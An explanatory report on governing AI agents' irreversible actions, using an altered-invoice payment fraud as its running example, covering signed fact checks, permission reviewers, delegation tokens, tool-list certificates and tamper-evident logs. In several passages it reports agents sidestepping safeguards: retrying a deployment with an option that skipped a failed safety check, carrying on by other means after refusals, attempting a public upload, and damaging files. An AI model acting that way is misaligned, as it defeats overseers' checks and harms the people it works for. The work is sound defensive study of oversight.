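No record of the agent's steps can show who owns the account ending in 7093. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions deal with such gaps. A pharmacist does not examine a doctor's reasoning before dispensing a controlled drug, but the prescription is valid only if certain facts hold, and separate authorities vouch for them. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes the same arrangement for irreversible acts by agents, with software deployment and prescribing as examples. For a payment, it could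 work like this:

1. The agent tells a service called the hub that it wants to pay an invoice. The hub issues a random identifier for this request and lists the facts that need confirmation.
2. The agent takes the identifier to each source. The bank confirms who holds the account, the purchasing system confirms that the order is open, and the warehouse confirms that the goods arrived. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
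3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifiers and the expiry times, and makes sure that no answer is missing. It then applies a fixed rule to the facts, and refuses unless the rule permits the payment.
4. If the payment passes, the hub either makes it or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so.

The agent acts as a courier. It carries the evidence but cannot forge it, because it doesn't hold the sources' signing keys.

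In the invoice case, source labels cannot distinguish the account ending in 7093 from the supplier's genuine new account, ending in 2286. The bank would report that the first does not belong to the supplier and confirm that the second does.

The signed answers need to be specific. In Salfeld-Nebgen's printed example, a testing service signs a statement that the tests passed, but the statement doesn't include the tested software's version. The identifier is random, so it doesn't indicate the version either. If the bank's answer similarly left out the account number, a hijacked agent could ask the bank about account 4410 and then ask the hub to pay account 7093. The bank's statement therefore has to include the account number, and the hub's rule has to compare it with the account being paid.

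Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges other limits. A signed statement can still mislead, for example if a thief has opened an account in the supplier's name. A fact can change between the confirmation and the payment, although a short expiry time leaves less time for this to happen. An agent could also break a harmful plan into steps that each satisfy the rules. Collecting several signed answers may take too long for routine actions. The paper presents a proof of concept without measurements, so it is unclear how much delay this would add to each payment.

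### Where the check sits and what it can see

A company usually already has four controls: a firewall, an identity system, protections on each machine and rules about sensitive data. Each works independently and uses only part of the available information. The firewall allows the fraudulent payment because the connection to the bank is permitted, and the identity system allows it because the login is valid.

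Tallam's five-plane architecture moves the decision on whether to allow an action to a single program, called the reasoning plane. This program sees the agent's plan, the people and agents it acts for, and what has happened in the session. The four existing controls (network, identity, endpoint and data) then carry out the program's decision. Besides allowing or denying an action, the program can pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back something already done.

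The design also ties approval to an ability, such as moving money, instead of to a named tool, so the agent can't avoid approval by switching tools. The main weakness is that the whole design depends on the reasoning plane, which Tallam assumes no attacker has compromised. Decisions took a few microseconds in a partial implementation, but Tallam has not tested the whole system with a live agent.

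Zhu and Wang put the check at a gateway in front of an application's tools. Along with each tool call, the agent states what it intends to do, for example "pay up to €8,400 for this order". The gateway compares that claim with the request and with the server's own records of what the user wanted. For amounts, the rule is:

amount in the request ≤ amount claimed ≤ amount the user authorised

The gateway denies the call if the claim contradicts a known fact, and sends the call for review if something is missing or uncertain. A claim can only make the outcome stricter. The same kind of check applies to destinations, but it would catch 7093 only if the server's record of the user's request came from a source other than the invoice.

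The gateway let through none of the 96 contradictions in the researchers' own scenarios. This mostly shows that the program follows its specification, since the researchers derived the expected answers from the same rules. The contribution of the agent's claims is less clear, because the server could compare the request with its records without them. In a small test based on AgentDojo, existing controls already held back all 12 attacks, and checking the claims changed those results to outright denials.

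| Design | Position of the check | What it can see | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaptein and colleagues | Before each step of every agent in the company | The path, the proposed step and facts shared between agents | Facts outside the company's records, such as who owns an account |
| Salfeld-Nebgen | Before a few designated acts | Signed facts from outside sources | How the agent arrived at the act |
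| Tallam | From the forming of the plan to the writing of the log | The plan, the chain of authority and the session | A compromise of the decision point itself |
| Zhu and Wang | In front of one application's tools | The agent's claims, the request and the server's records | Actions that bypass the gateway |

A company could combine these, for example by keeping the invoice agent under path rules at all times and requiring the bank's signed confirmation only for payments to new accounts.

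### How well people review requests

Many designs send hard cases to a person. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39% of them, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

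Anthropic then paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews the actions, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had a product to promote. But the lower refusal rate later in sessions is hard to explain without fatigue.

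*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a reviewer's attention is limited. A reviewer may read every request if there are only five, but is likely to click "approve" on a malicious action if it is the three-hundredth. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear.

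People approve fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gives them better information. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge requests, half of which were unsafe. The volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, and 32.5% when the prompt showed the user's original restriction and a full log of events. They approved 24.2% when the prompt connected the relevant events and described their combined effect, although the difference between the last two rates could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the connected events, compared with 16 seconds with the conventional prompt.

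For a payment, "Pay €8,400 to Supplier Ltd?" is a poor approval request. A better one would show that the account number, 7093, came from an email and that the supplier file lists 4410.

### Automated reviewers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the first version of its automated reviewer. A fast filter checks each action that the standing rules don't already permit, and a slower model re-examines the actions the filter flags. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, which reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and rejects 7, and the agent stops to ask a person 3 times.

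The table puts these reviewers beside the people in the two studies above.

| Reviewer | Test | Unsafe actions let through | Ordinary actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid testers | One planted dangerous command each | 86.4% | Not reported |
| Auto mode | The same commands | 11.0% | Not reported |
| Auto mode, first version | 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request, and 10,000 ordinary calls | 17% | 0.4% |
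| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions that exceeded the request, and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Volunteers with a conventional prompt | Requests in Hossain and colleagues' study | 55.0% | 8.3% |
| Volunteers with connected events | The same study | 24.2% | 14.2% |

Results depend heavily on the test, so only rows that share a test are directly comparable. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks with a clear goal but an unclear scope, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. This was partly because auto mode allows file edits inside the project without review, so 37% of the actions that changed something never reached the reviewer. Of the actions it did review, the reviewer missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer.

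In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the first version detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" without meaning that the agent could overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds tool results, so that hidden instructions in a document cannot influence the reviewer, and the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer to approve something. A reviewer of this kind would see the company's instruction to pay invoices and a payment to 7093, but not the invoice, the purchase order or the supplier file, so it could not tell that the number was wrong.

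Trębacz and colleagues say that testers managed to mislead Auto-review, and don't expect such systems to provide guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Objections to rules and limits

One objection is that nobody can write a rule for every action in advance. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compared the security instructions that developers write for Claude Code with its built-in permission rules. In an automated count, 16.6% of the instructions had a matching control, and human checks suggested that even this figure was too high. For instance, enforcing "Never commit secrets" requires inspecting a file's contents, which permission patterns do not do. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems. None fully combined low user effort, formally defined rules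 and enforcement that does not rely on an AI's judgement.

A partial answer is to refuse any action that no rule allows, and to write rules about consequences instead of commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) studies plain-language rules about spending, sending, deleting and accessing private information. But the policy engine still has to recognise these consequences, and it may not detect a payment made by a script that the agent writes and runs as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running such code in an isolated environment that reports each operation, which they regard as unfinished engineering.

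Agents may also try another way to do the same thing after a refusal. A user interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by other means, and could not tell whether it still respected the limit the user had intended. Anthropic reports that one agent, after its deployment failed a safety check, tried again with an option that skipped the check. Auto mode therefore hands control back to a person after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't help if the agent's second attempt succeeds.

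Another objection is that limits make agents less useful. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first with full access and then with restricted network access, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Every agent did worse:

| Agent's model | Change in success rate | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167% |
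| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21% |

The strictest policy made seven tasks impossible by forbidding something they required. Davidovich and colleagues did not tell the agents about the restrictions, so the agents discovered them only when a command failed. Most of the extra failures were runs that timed out or ended with a wrong answer. Agents that are told about the restrictions might waste less effort, though the study did not test this. Restrictions might also hinder an invoice agent less than a coding agent, because an invoice agent needs only a few tools.

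A permitted service can do more than the person who permitted it realised, which may be the hardest problem. In July 2026, a service that agents were allowed to use became an unintended route out. An allowlist of addresses offers little protection against this, because the same code-hosting site can both store a company's private files and make them public. In a case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. The reviewer now checks whether code is being uploaded to a public, private or trusted destination.

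For the invoice agent, the bank is such a service. The company cannot remove it from the allowlist, and a connection to the bank looks the same whether the money goes to account 4410 or 7093. The check therefore has to examine the account number in each payment.

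## Passing authority from people to agents and between agents

A bank accepts a payment order because it comes from a valid login. Suppose the company's British branch uses a single login, "accounts payable", for two clerks and three agents. After a fraud, the bank's log shows that accounts payable sent £4,200 to the account ending in 7093. Nobody can tell from that entry which clerk or agent placed the order. The branch also can't shut out one agent without changing the password for everyone.

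When an agent uses a person's own login, its actions appear in the log under that person's name, even though the person may have been away at the time. The agent also gains access to everything that person can do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal gives it every patient record, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process because it handles only text. The agent makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician overlooks its standard caveat about missing information. If the login had identified the agent and its limitations, the portal could have requested a human review.

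### What an agent's identity has to include

Giving each agent its own name helps, but a bank can learn very little from a name alone. The agent's identity has to be tied to four things.

| Tied to | What the bank or an investigator can then do |
|---|---|
| An owner | Find the person or company that the agent acts for |
| A purpose | Notice when an agent that should read invoices starts ordering goods |
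| A set of tools | Notice when the agent can do something that nobody approved |
| An expiry | Refuse credentials left over from a finished task |

South and colleagues add this information to OAuth and its login extension, OpenID Connect. Their design uses three tokens, which here means pieces of signed data, not pieces of text:

- The user's ID token comes from the login service and identifies the person, in this case Maya, who runs the branch's accounts.
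- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations.
- The delegation token carries Maya's signature and refers to the other two, for example by their hashes. It sets out what the agent may do, and when the permission expires or how a service can find out that Maya has withdrawn it.

A bank that trusts the login service can then verify that it is dealing with an agent, that the agent acts for Maya, and that Maya allowed this kind of action.

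Maya wants to allow payments of "up to £5,000 to known suppliers". "Known" could mean anyone who has ever sent the branch an invoice, including the thief. South and colleagues consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce on its own. They suggest having a language model turn it into a structured rule, which the person corrects and approves. Maya's rule would then refer to a list of, say, 212 numbered suppliers.

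Many agent systems lack basic identity checks. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) cites a 2025 scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP now includes OAuth as an option. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey, finds that MCP and A2A, a standard for communication between agents, cover authentication and broad permissions but not limits on individual operations.

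### One grant, narrowed at each step

The branch divides its invoice work between a coordinating agent, an extraction agent that reads invoices, and a payment agent. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) lets authority pass between them in a token that grows by one signed block at each handover:

1. Maya's system creates and signs block 0, which sets the limits for everything that follows.
2. The coordinating agent adds a block for the extraction agent, with fewer permissions, and signs it.
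3. When the invoice data comes back, the coordinating agent adds a different block to another copy of Maya's token, for the payment agent.
4. The payment agent sends its token to the bank with the payment order. The bank verifies Maya's and the coordinating agent's signatures and checks the order against the conditions in both blocks.
5. The payment agent can add a final block that reports the result and the cost.

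| Signed by | Given to | Tools | Limit | May pay | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Coordinating agent | Read attachments, look up suppliers, pay | £5,000 | All 212 suppliers | 17:00 |
| Coordinating agent | Extraction agent | Read attachments, look up suppliers | £0 | Nobody | 10:15 |
| Coordinating agent | Payment agent | Pay | £4,200 | Supplier 118 | 10:15 |

At each handover, the new permissions must fit inside the old ones:

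new tools ⊆ old tools, new limit ≤ old limit, new payees ⊆ old payees, new expiry ≤ old expiry

Here ⊆ means that everything in the new set is also in the old one. The bank applies the conditions in every block, so a later block can add restrictions but can't cancel earlier ones. If the extraction agent added a block granting someone the payment tool, verification would fail. Maya can also limit the number of handovers, and each block must include a reason for the handover.

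Ordinary OAuth does this less well, according to Prakash. Only the central authorisation server can narrow a permission, and when an agent exchanges one token for another, the new token contains no record of the original chain.

Prakash made 600 attempts to misuse AIP tokens, 100 for each of six kinds of attack, and AIP rejected them all. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but missed handovers beyond the allowed number and handovers with a blank reason. Ordinary tokens have no rule for either, so the comparison was bound to favour AIP. AIP's rule requiring a reason is weak, because any text satisfies it. AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to a tool call, measured on one machine.

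The final block is only the agent's own report unless someone else checks the result and signs too. *InterSAGE* (2026), a competing protocol, points out that AIP's single-issuer design also does not catch an operator that widens an agent's capabilities.

### Limits on each payment and in total

Maya's "up to £5,000" could apply to each payment or to the whole day. AIP sets a limit on each token. Its verification ensures that the limit never grows along the chain, but does not add up what the agent has spent. The payment agent could therefore use its token twice before 10:15 and send £8,400, unless the bank blocks repeated use. The coordinating agent could also issue ten tokens for £5,000 each.

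More signatures wouldn't fix this, because spending one copy of a token doesn't change the other copies. Something has to keep a shared total, and Prakash leaves that to the software that runs the agents.

Withdrawing permission raises a similar problem. If Maya cancels the job at 10:10, the payment agent's token still works for another five minutes. The first version of AIP has no working system for revoking tokens, so it relies on them expiring within an hour. Zhou and Zhang warn that a sub-agent may carry on after the agent above it has changed its plan. They describe a system, VERA, that tracks who authorised whom and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains. With VERA, Maya could cancel her own grant without disrupting work another manager had given the same agent.

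### Signed payment mandates

The payments industry is developing its own version of such grants. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a system, originally from Google, in which a signed "mandate" authorises an agent to buy something. A person who will not be present for the purchase first approves limits on a screen controlled by ordinary software, not a language model. This creates an open mandate containing the limits and the agent's public key. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs a closed mandate for that one payment, which the payment companies check against the open one. The closed mandate includes a hash of the checkout that the seller signed, so nobody can reuse the mandate for a different purchase.

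An open mandate can restrict the amount, the payees, the dates and the number of payments. It can also set a total budget, and the rules in AP2's *Payment Mandate* require whoever verifies it to keep count:

amount requested + amount already spent ≤ budget

With a £5,000 budget, Maya's agent could make one payment of £4,200, but a second would fail because it would bring the total to £8,400. The specification is unclear about units. It defines the maximum for a single payment as a whole number of cents, yet its example is 100.50. The budget has no stated unit, and its example of 1000.00 looks like dollars. Two companies that read these fields differently could disagree about Maya's limit by a factor of 100.

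The way AP2 identifies a payee matters more for the altered invoice. A payee has an identifier, a name and an optional website, but no bank account number. Suppose the thief sends an invoice in the name of supplier 118, but replaces the account ending in 4410 with one ending in 7093. The extraction agent passes on the new account, and the payment agent orders a payment of £4,200 to it for supplier 118. The supplier is on Maya's list and the amount is within the limit, so a check of those two fields would let the payment through. AP2 is meant for online shopping, where a seller's payment processor takes part, so it may not have needed to handle this case. It does allow new kinds of constraint, so the branch could add one that ties supplier 118 to the account ending in 4410, as long as the companies that verify the mandate support it.

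The current AP2 specification also does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. The coordinating agent could hold Maya's mandate, but there is not yet a defined way for it to hand a smaller part of that mandate to the payment agent.

These standards are still at an early stage. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group known for passwordless logins, announced work on agent authentication and payments. The work builds on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which records what a user approved. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026), members from Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2 still has a pre-release version number.

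EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, argues in a draft open for comment until 30 September 2026 that recurring purchases and cumulative budgets may need a record that all the companies involved can consult. Its proposed "Intent Services" would let those companies register, look up and manage what the customer authorised. If such a service recorded each payment against Maya's budget, two banks could not each approve £4,200 without knowing about the other's approval.

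### When an agent gains a tool

Suppose the server that holds the supplier file adds an "update supplier" tool. The extraction agent's harness loads the new tool list, and the agent can now change suppliers' bank details. Its login covers the new tool because the branch issued it for the whole supplier file. If the next invoice contains hidden instructions, the agent could replace 4410 with 7093 in the file, and the thief's account would then pass later checks against that file.

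Zhou calls this silent capability escalation. A service that checked only the login would accept the update, while one that checked the narrowed grant on every call would refuse it, because the grant covers only lookups.

Zhou's remedy is a certificate for each agent that includes a hash of its tool list. The certificate also names the agent's model, its public key, the person or agent that authorised it, and the dates between which it is valid. It sets limits on the sensitivity of the credentials the agent may use, the models it may pass work to, the rate of its requests and the number of further handovers. The hash is

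H = SHA-256(list of every tool's name, version, hash and permissions)

with the list in a standard order. Adding a tool changes H, but a new user message or a saved memory does not. When the agent asks to use a credential, such as the login for the supplier file, a verifier goes through four phases:

1. **Chain integrity.** The chain of certificates must start from a trusted source, every signature must be valid, and the limits must narrow at each link.
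2. **Capability binding.** The verifier hashes the agent's current tool list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate.
3. **Trust constraints.** The credential must not be more sensitive than the certificate allows.
4. **Revocation.** Nobody may have withdrawn the certificate.

With the new update tool, the extraction agent would fail the second phase and lose its access until someone approved a new certificate.

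Zhou reports 97 microseconds per check for the certificate chain alone. Comparing the hashes takes less than a microsecond. The whole procedure, including a log entry, takes about 0.62 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 50 to 500 milliseconds of a typical tool call. A slower version takes 13.8 milliseconds to verify, but lets an agent prove facts about its certificate without revealing all of it. The branch could use that version with outsiders to avoid showing them its full list of tools.

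The hash covers the source code of an open-source tool, but only the public description (name, version and interface) of a closed one. The company behind a closed tool can therefore replace the code without changing the description, and the certificate will still match. A replay check might reveal the change if it affects the agent's behaviour.

The check also depends on an accurate tool list. A compromised harness could submit the approved list while using an extra tool, unless all tool calls must pass through the checking program. The list is also uninformative for some tools. Zhou acknowledges that a certificate can record that an agent may run code, but not what the code will do.

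Keeping certificates current may create another weakness. Ten tools updated weekly would require about 520 new certificates a year, so Zhou suggests approving ranges of versions and renewing certificates automatically. But a malicious update within an approved range could be accepted. If the renewal program signs whatever list it receives, it defeats Zhou's requirement that a person or organisation approve each change.

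### One unverifiable agent in a chain

Certificates establish which agents took part, but not whether each one ran its declared model. Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem concerns what happens when this cannot be checked for one agent in a chain.

Call Maya v₀ and number the agents in the order in which they handle the work: the coordinating agent is v₁, the extraction agent v₂ and the payment agent v₃. Let v_k be the first agent whose computation nobody can verify. The theorem then states:

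for every i > k, nobody can verify that the output of v_i came from a legitimate chain of computation starting at v₀

This holds even if v_i itself passes every replay check. Suppose the extraction agent's runs cannot be verified, so k = 2. A replay of the payment agent can show that its declared model, given 7093, orders a payment to 7093. But that input came from the extraction agent, and nobody can show that that agent's declared model produced it. The proof repeats this argument for each later agent.

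Maya authorised the coordinating agent, which authorised the payment agent, and every signature in that chain of authority can still be valid. But the account number came through the extraction agent. That agent has no authority to pay anyone but, like the quarantined model in CaMeL, it can influence where the money goes.

Zhou suggests using a human check, trusted hardware or a duplicate run to restore verification after such an agent. Zhou also recommends putting the models with the most repeatable outputs in the middle of a chain and the least repeatable ones only at the end. This protects later agents, but it is questionable advice for payments because the last agent is often the one that moves the money.

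An output can also be correct even if nobody can verify how an agent produced it. The stored invoice is enough to show that the extraction agent copied 7093 accurately, but a judgement such as "this supplier looks reliable" would be much harder to check that way.

### What a broken chain means for responsibility

The extraction agent's signature shows that it reported 7093 but, as Zhou notes, does not prove that it carried out the declared computation. The theorem therefore identifies where verification stops, which may not be where the mistake happened. Here, the false number was already in the invoice.

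The break also doesn't excuse anyone before or after it. The payment agent's operator could have compared the number with the supplier file, whichever model extracted it, and Maya could have specified an account for each supplier in her original grant.

When the evidence is not enough to identify a single source of error, an audit can list all the possible ones. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this for disputed bills for model use, which may involve a user, a harness, a broker and a model provider. If the records show a violation but not exactly where it began, the system reports a "responsibility interval" that includes every party where it could have begun.

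If the branch had kept only the extraction agent's signed output, it could not rule out the invoice's sender, the mail host, the harness or the extraction agent as the source of the false account number. The stored invoice and a matching receipt from the mail host would rule out the harness and the extraction agent. Whether the branch should still bear the loss for not phoning the supplier is a legal question.

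## Keeping logs that cannot be altered unnoticed

The supplier complains three weeks after run 5518, and until then the log sits on the company's own servers. Anyone who can write to those disks can change the log before an investigator sees it. A tamper-evident log lets someone else detect the change, though it doesn't prevent it.

### A chain of three records

A hash chain links the three records that run 5518 produced. Each record's hash covers its own content and the previous record's hash, which is how Rajagopalan and Rao link states of the context.

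The first record has no predecessor, so it has a row of zeros where the previous record's hash would go. The four-character hashes below are invented, and real SHA-256 hashes are usually written with 64 characters.

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read attachment: €8,400, account ending 7093 | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Looked up purchase order: €8,400, no bank details | 3f9a | b27c |
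| 3 | Paid €8,400 to account ending 7093 | b27c | 5d08 |

Suppose someone at the company wants it to look as if the agent had checked the supplier file. They change record 2 to "Looked up supplier: account ending 7093", and the hash of the new text is e610. If they leave b27c as the record's hash, it no longer matches the text. If they replace it with e610, it no longer matches the previous hash listed in record 3, which is still b27c. Anyone can find the mismatch by recomputing the chain, without a secret key.

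But the same person could delete record 3, which would remove the payment from the log and leave the other two records as a valid chain. They could also change record 2, copy e610 into record 3 and compute a new hash for record 3, say 91ee. The chain would still be valid, but it would describe a run that never happened.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 records. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing the change to the last record each time. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small open-source recorder that detected all 2,000 alterations in Nakrani's own test. Nobody rebuilt the chain in those trials, though Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could. At the speeds Nakrani measured, rebuilding a chain of 100,000 records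 would take a few seconds.

A witness outside the company can catch both tricks with two numbers, the count of records and the latest hash. After run 5518, the witness holds a count of 3 and the hash 5d08. Deleting the payment leaves only two records, and rebuilding the chain changes the latest hash to 91ee. The witness can tell that the log has changed, but it can't restore the original because it never sees the invoice. It also protects only the records that existed when the company last reported to it. If the company reports at midnight, it has about ten hours to rewrite the record of a payment made at 14:02.

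Checking the two numbers also exposes a fork, in which the company shows one valid chain to the supplier and a different one to its insurer. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests, checking the chain alone detected none of the forks, while comparing it with a published hash detected all of them.

### Batches, Merkle trees and anchors

Contacting the witness after every record is slow and can be expensive. With a plain chain, the supplier would also need every later record, including those about other suppliers, to connect one payment to the latest hash. A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining a batch of hashes in pairs.

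Suppose a batch has four records with hashes a, b, c and d. The recorder hashes a and b together to get ab, hashes c and d together to get cd, and hashes ab and cd together to get a single root. To prove that the third record belongs to the batch, the company gives the supplier that record, d and ab. The supplier computes c, then cd, then the root, and compares the root with the witness's copy. For a batch of 1,024 records, the proof needs ten hashes besides the record itself, instead of two. *Right to History* cites an earlier result in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof.

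Anchoring means placing the root somewhere the operator can't change it, such as a timestamping service, a public log, a newspaper or a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish one value per batch on a blockchain:

R(t) = H( M(t) ‖ R(t−1) )

H is the hash function, M(t) is the Merkle root of batch t, and R(t−1) is the value published for the batch before it, so removing a whole batch leaves a visible gap. They measured the computation each anchor needs and estimated the cost for 100,000 records, assuming one record per second:

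| Records per batch | Longest wait for an anchor | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

If an invoice agent writes only 200 records a day, a batch of 100 would take half a day to fill. The company would do better to anchor at set intervals, or to anchor each payment individually for about a quarter of a cent on the cheaper network. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests a similar split, with individual anchors for approvals and outside tool calls and periodic batches for routine messages.

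Many companies won't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider one justified when the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust. If the company and its supplier already accept the same audit firm, that firm can hold the roots.

### The precedent of website certificates

The web already has logs of this kind. Browsers use certificates to check that a public key belongs to a particular website, and hundreds of certificate authorities can vouch for sites. In 2011, attackers compromised one of these authorities, DigiNotar, and used it to issue malicious certificates. Engineers at Google then began work on Certificate Transparency, which requires authorities to record certificates in public logs.

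*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) explains how Certificate Transparency works. When a certificate authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to add it to a Merkle tree, typically within 24 hours. Monitors download the logs, look for certificates that the website's owner never requested, and check that each new root reflects only additions to the tree. Chrome, Firefox and Safari require at least two of these promises for each certificate. The logs have exposed misconduct, including rogue certificates from Symantec.

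A dishonest log can still show different trees to different people, or sign a promise to add a certificate and never add it. None of the browsers Treitz examined checks for itself that a certificate is in the log, partly because checking would reveal to the log which sites the user visits. Treitz found in a formal analysis that the basic system identifies the culprits only if the log is honest. For users who have opted in, Chrome sends a random sample of these promises to a monitor run by Google. This kind of auditing can remove the need to trust the log, which can't be done by having the parties compare the roots they have seen.

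An agent's log needs the same follow-up, because a signed promise to record a payment does little good unless someone checks for the record. Agents also lack the pressure that browsers put on certificate authorities, since a bank will carry out a payment order without proof that anyone logged it. If banks demanded such proof, an agent could not make an unlogged payment through them. *The Agent Record* (August 2026), a draft standard for logs that witnesses countersign, states that no deployed standard lets an outsider verify an agent's history without trusting its operator or platform.

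### A current package: halo-record

Halo-record is an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that writes one line to a file for each tool call, model call, data access or approval. According to PyPI's *halo-record* page, the package puts each record into a standard form and chains the records with SHA-256. A witness receives only the record count and the latest hash.

An operator who holds the only copy of a chain can edit it and seal it again, as the rebuilt chain for run 5518 shows. The project page acknowledges that such a chain doesn't prove the log is complete, but wrongly claims it proves that nobody edited or reordered it. The chain constrains the operator only once someone else has a copy of its latest hash. When a reader raised the problem in the launch thread, brian_kuan's *Show HN*, Kuan replied that the schedule of checkpoints serves this purpose and that customers would notice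 a missed one, which assumes that customers are watching.

Kuan runs the recorder inside the agent's own program because a gateway for model requests can't detect when the agent reads a database or writes a file. But a fault or an attacker in that program may also affect the recorder.

Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries of a tool call's inputs, not the inputs themselves. The project page says this keeps secrets and personal data out "by construction". According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (August 2026), the redaction matches patterns of common formats, so a secret in an unusual format could get through. The company would also have to store the invoice itself separately.

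Kuan told Help Net Security that most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. He plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service. One commenter in the launch thread thought the main difficulty was the lack of a well-known witness.

### What each mechanism supports

Even when the chain and the witness agree, people can overstate what they prove. Brömme's evidence model tries to prevent this by stating every claim in six parts. Suppose a clerk approved the payment in run 5518:

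- **Event:** the clerk's approval of a €8,400 payment.
- **Property:** the company recorded an approval.
- **Mechanism:** a signed record, a reference to the record before it and an anchored hash.
- **Assumptions:** the key belongs to the clerk and nobody else has used it.
- **Limitation:** the record doesn't show that the clerk had authority to approve the payment, or looked at the account number.
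- **Threat addressed:** someone later denies or alters the approval.

Anchors and sequence numbers have limits too, just as hashes and signatures do:

| Mechanism | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The stored invoice matches the one the company hashed | Whether the account number is right |
| Signature | The clerk's key signed the approval | Whether the clerk had permission to approve it |
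| External anchor | The record existed no later than the time of the anchor | When exactly the event happened, and which of two events came first |
| Sequence number | The recorder put the events in this order | Whether one caused the other, or something else happened in parallel |

If the company anchors a batch at 15:00, someone could still add an approval to it at 14:40, after the 14:02 payment. Anchoring the two records separately doesn't prove their order either, because fees and delays can lead a blockchain to confirm entries in a different order from the events. The order is clear if the first record was anchored before the time another party recorded for the second event. For example, if the approval's anchor dates from 13:50 and the bank's signed receipt puts the payment at 14:02, the approval record existed first.

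### Records that nobody wrote

None of these mechanisms can reveal an event that never entered the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by giving a coding harness a hash chain and making it write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

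Harnesses also lose records by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. These and one other kind of rejected reply left gaps in 19 of 28 runs, and nothing in the records showed that anything was missing. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

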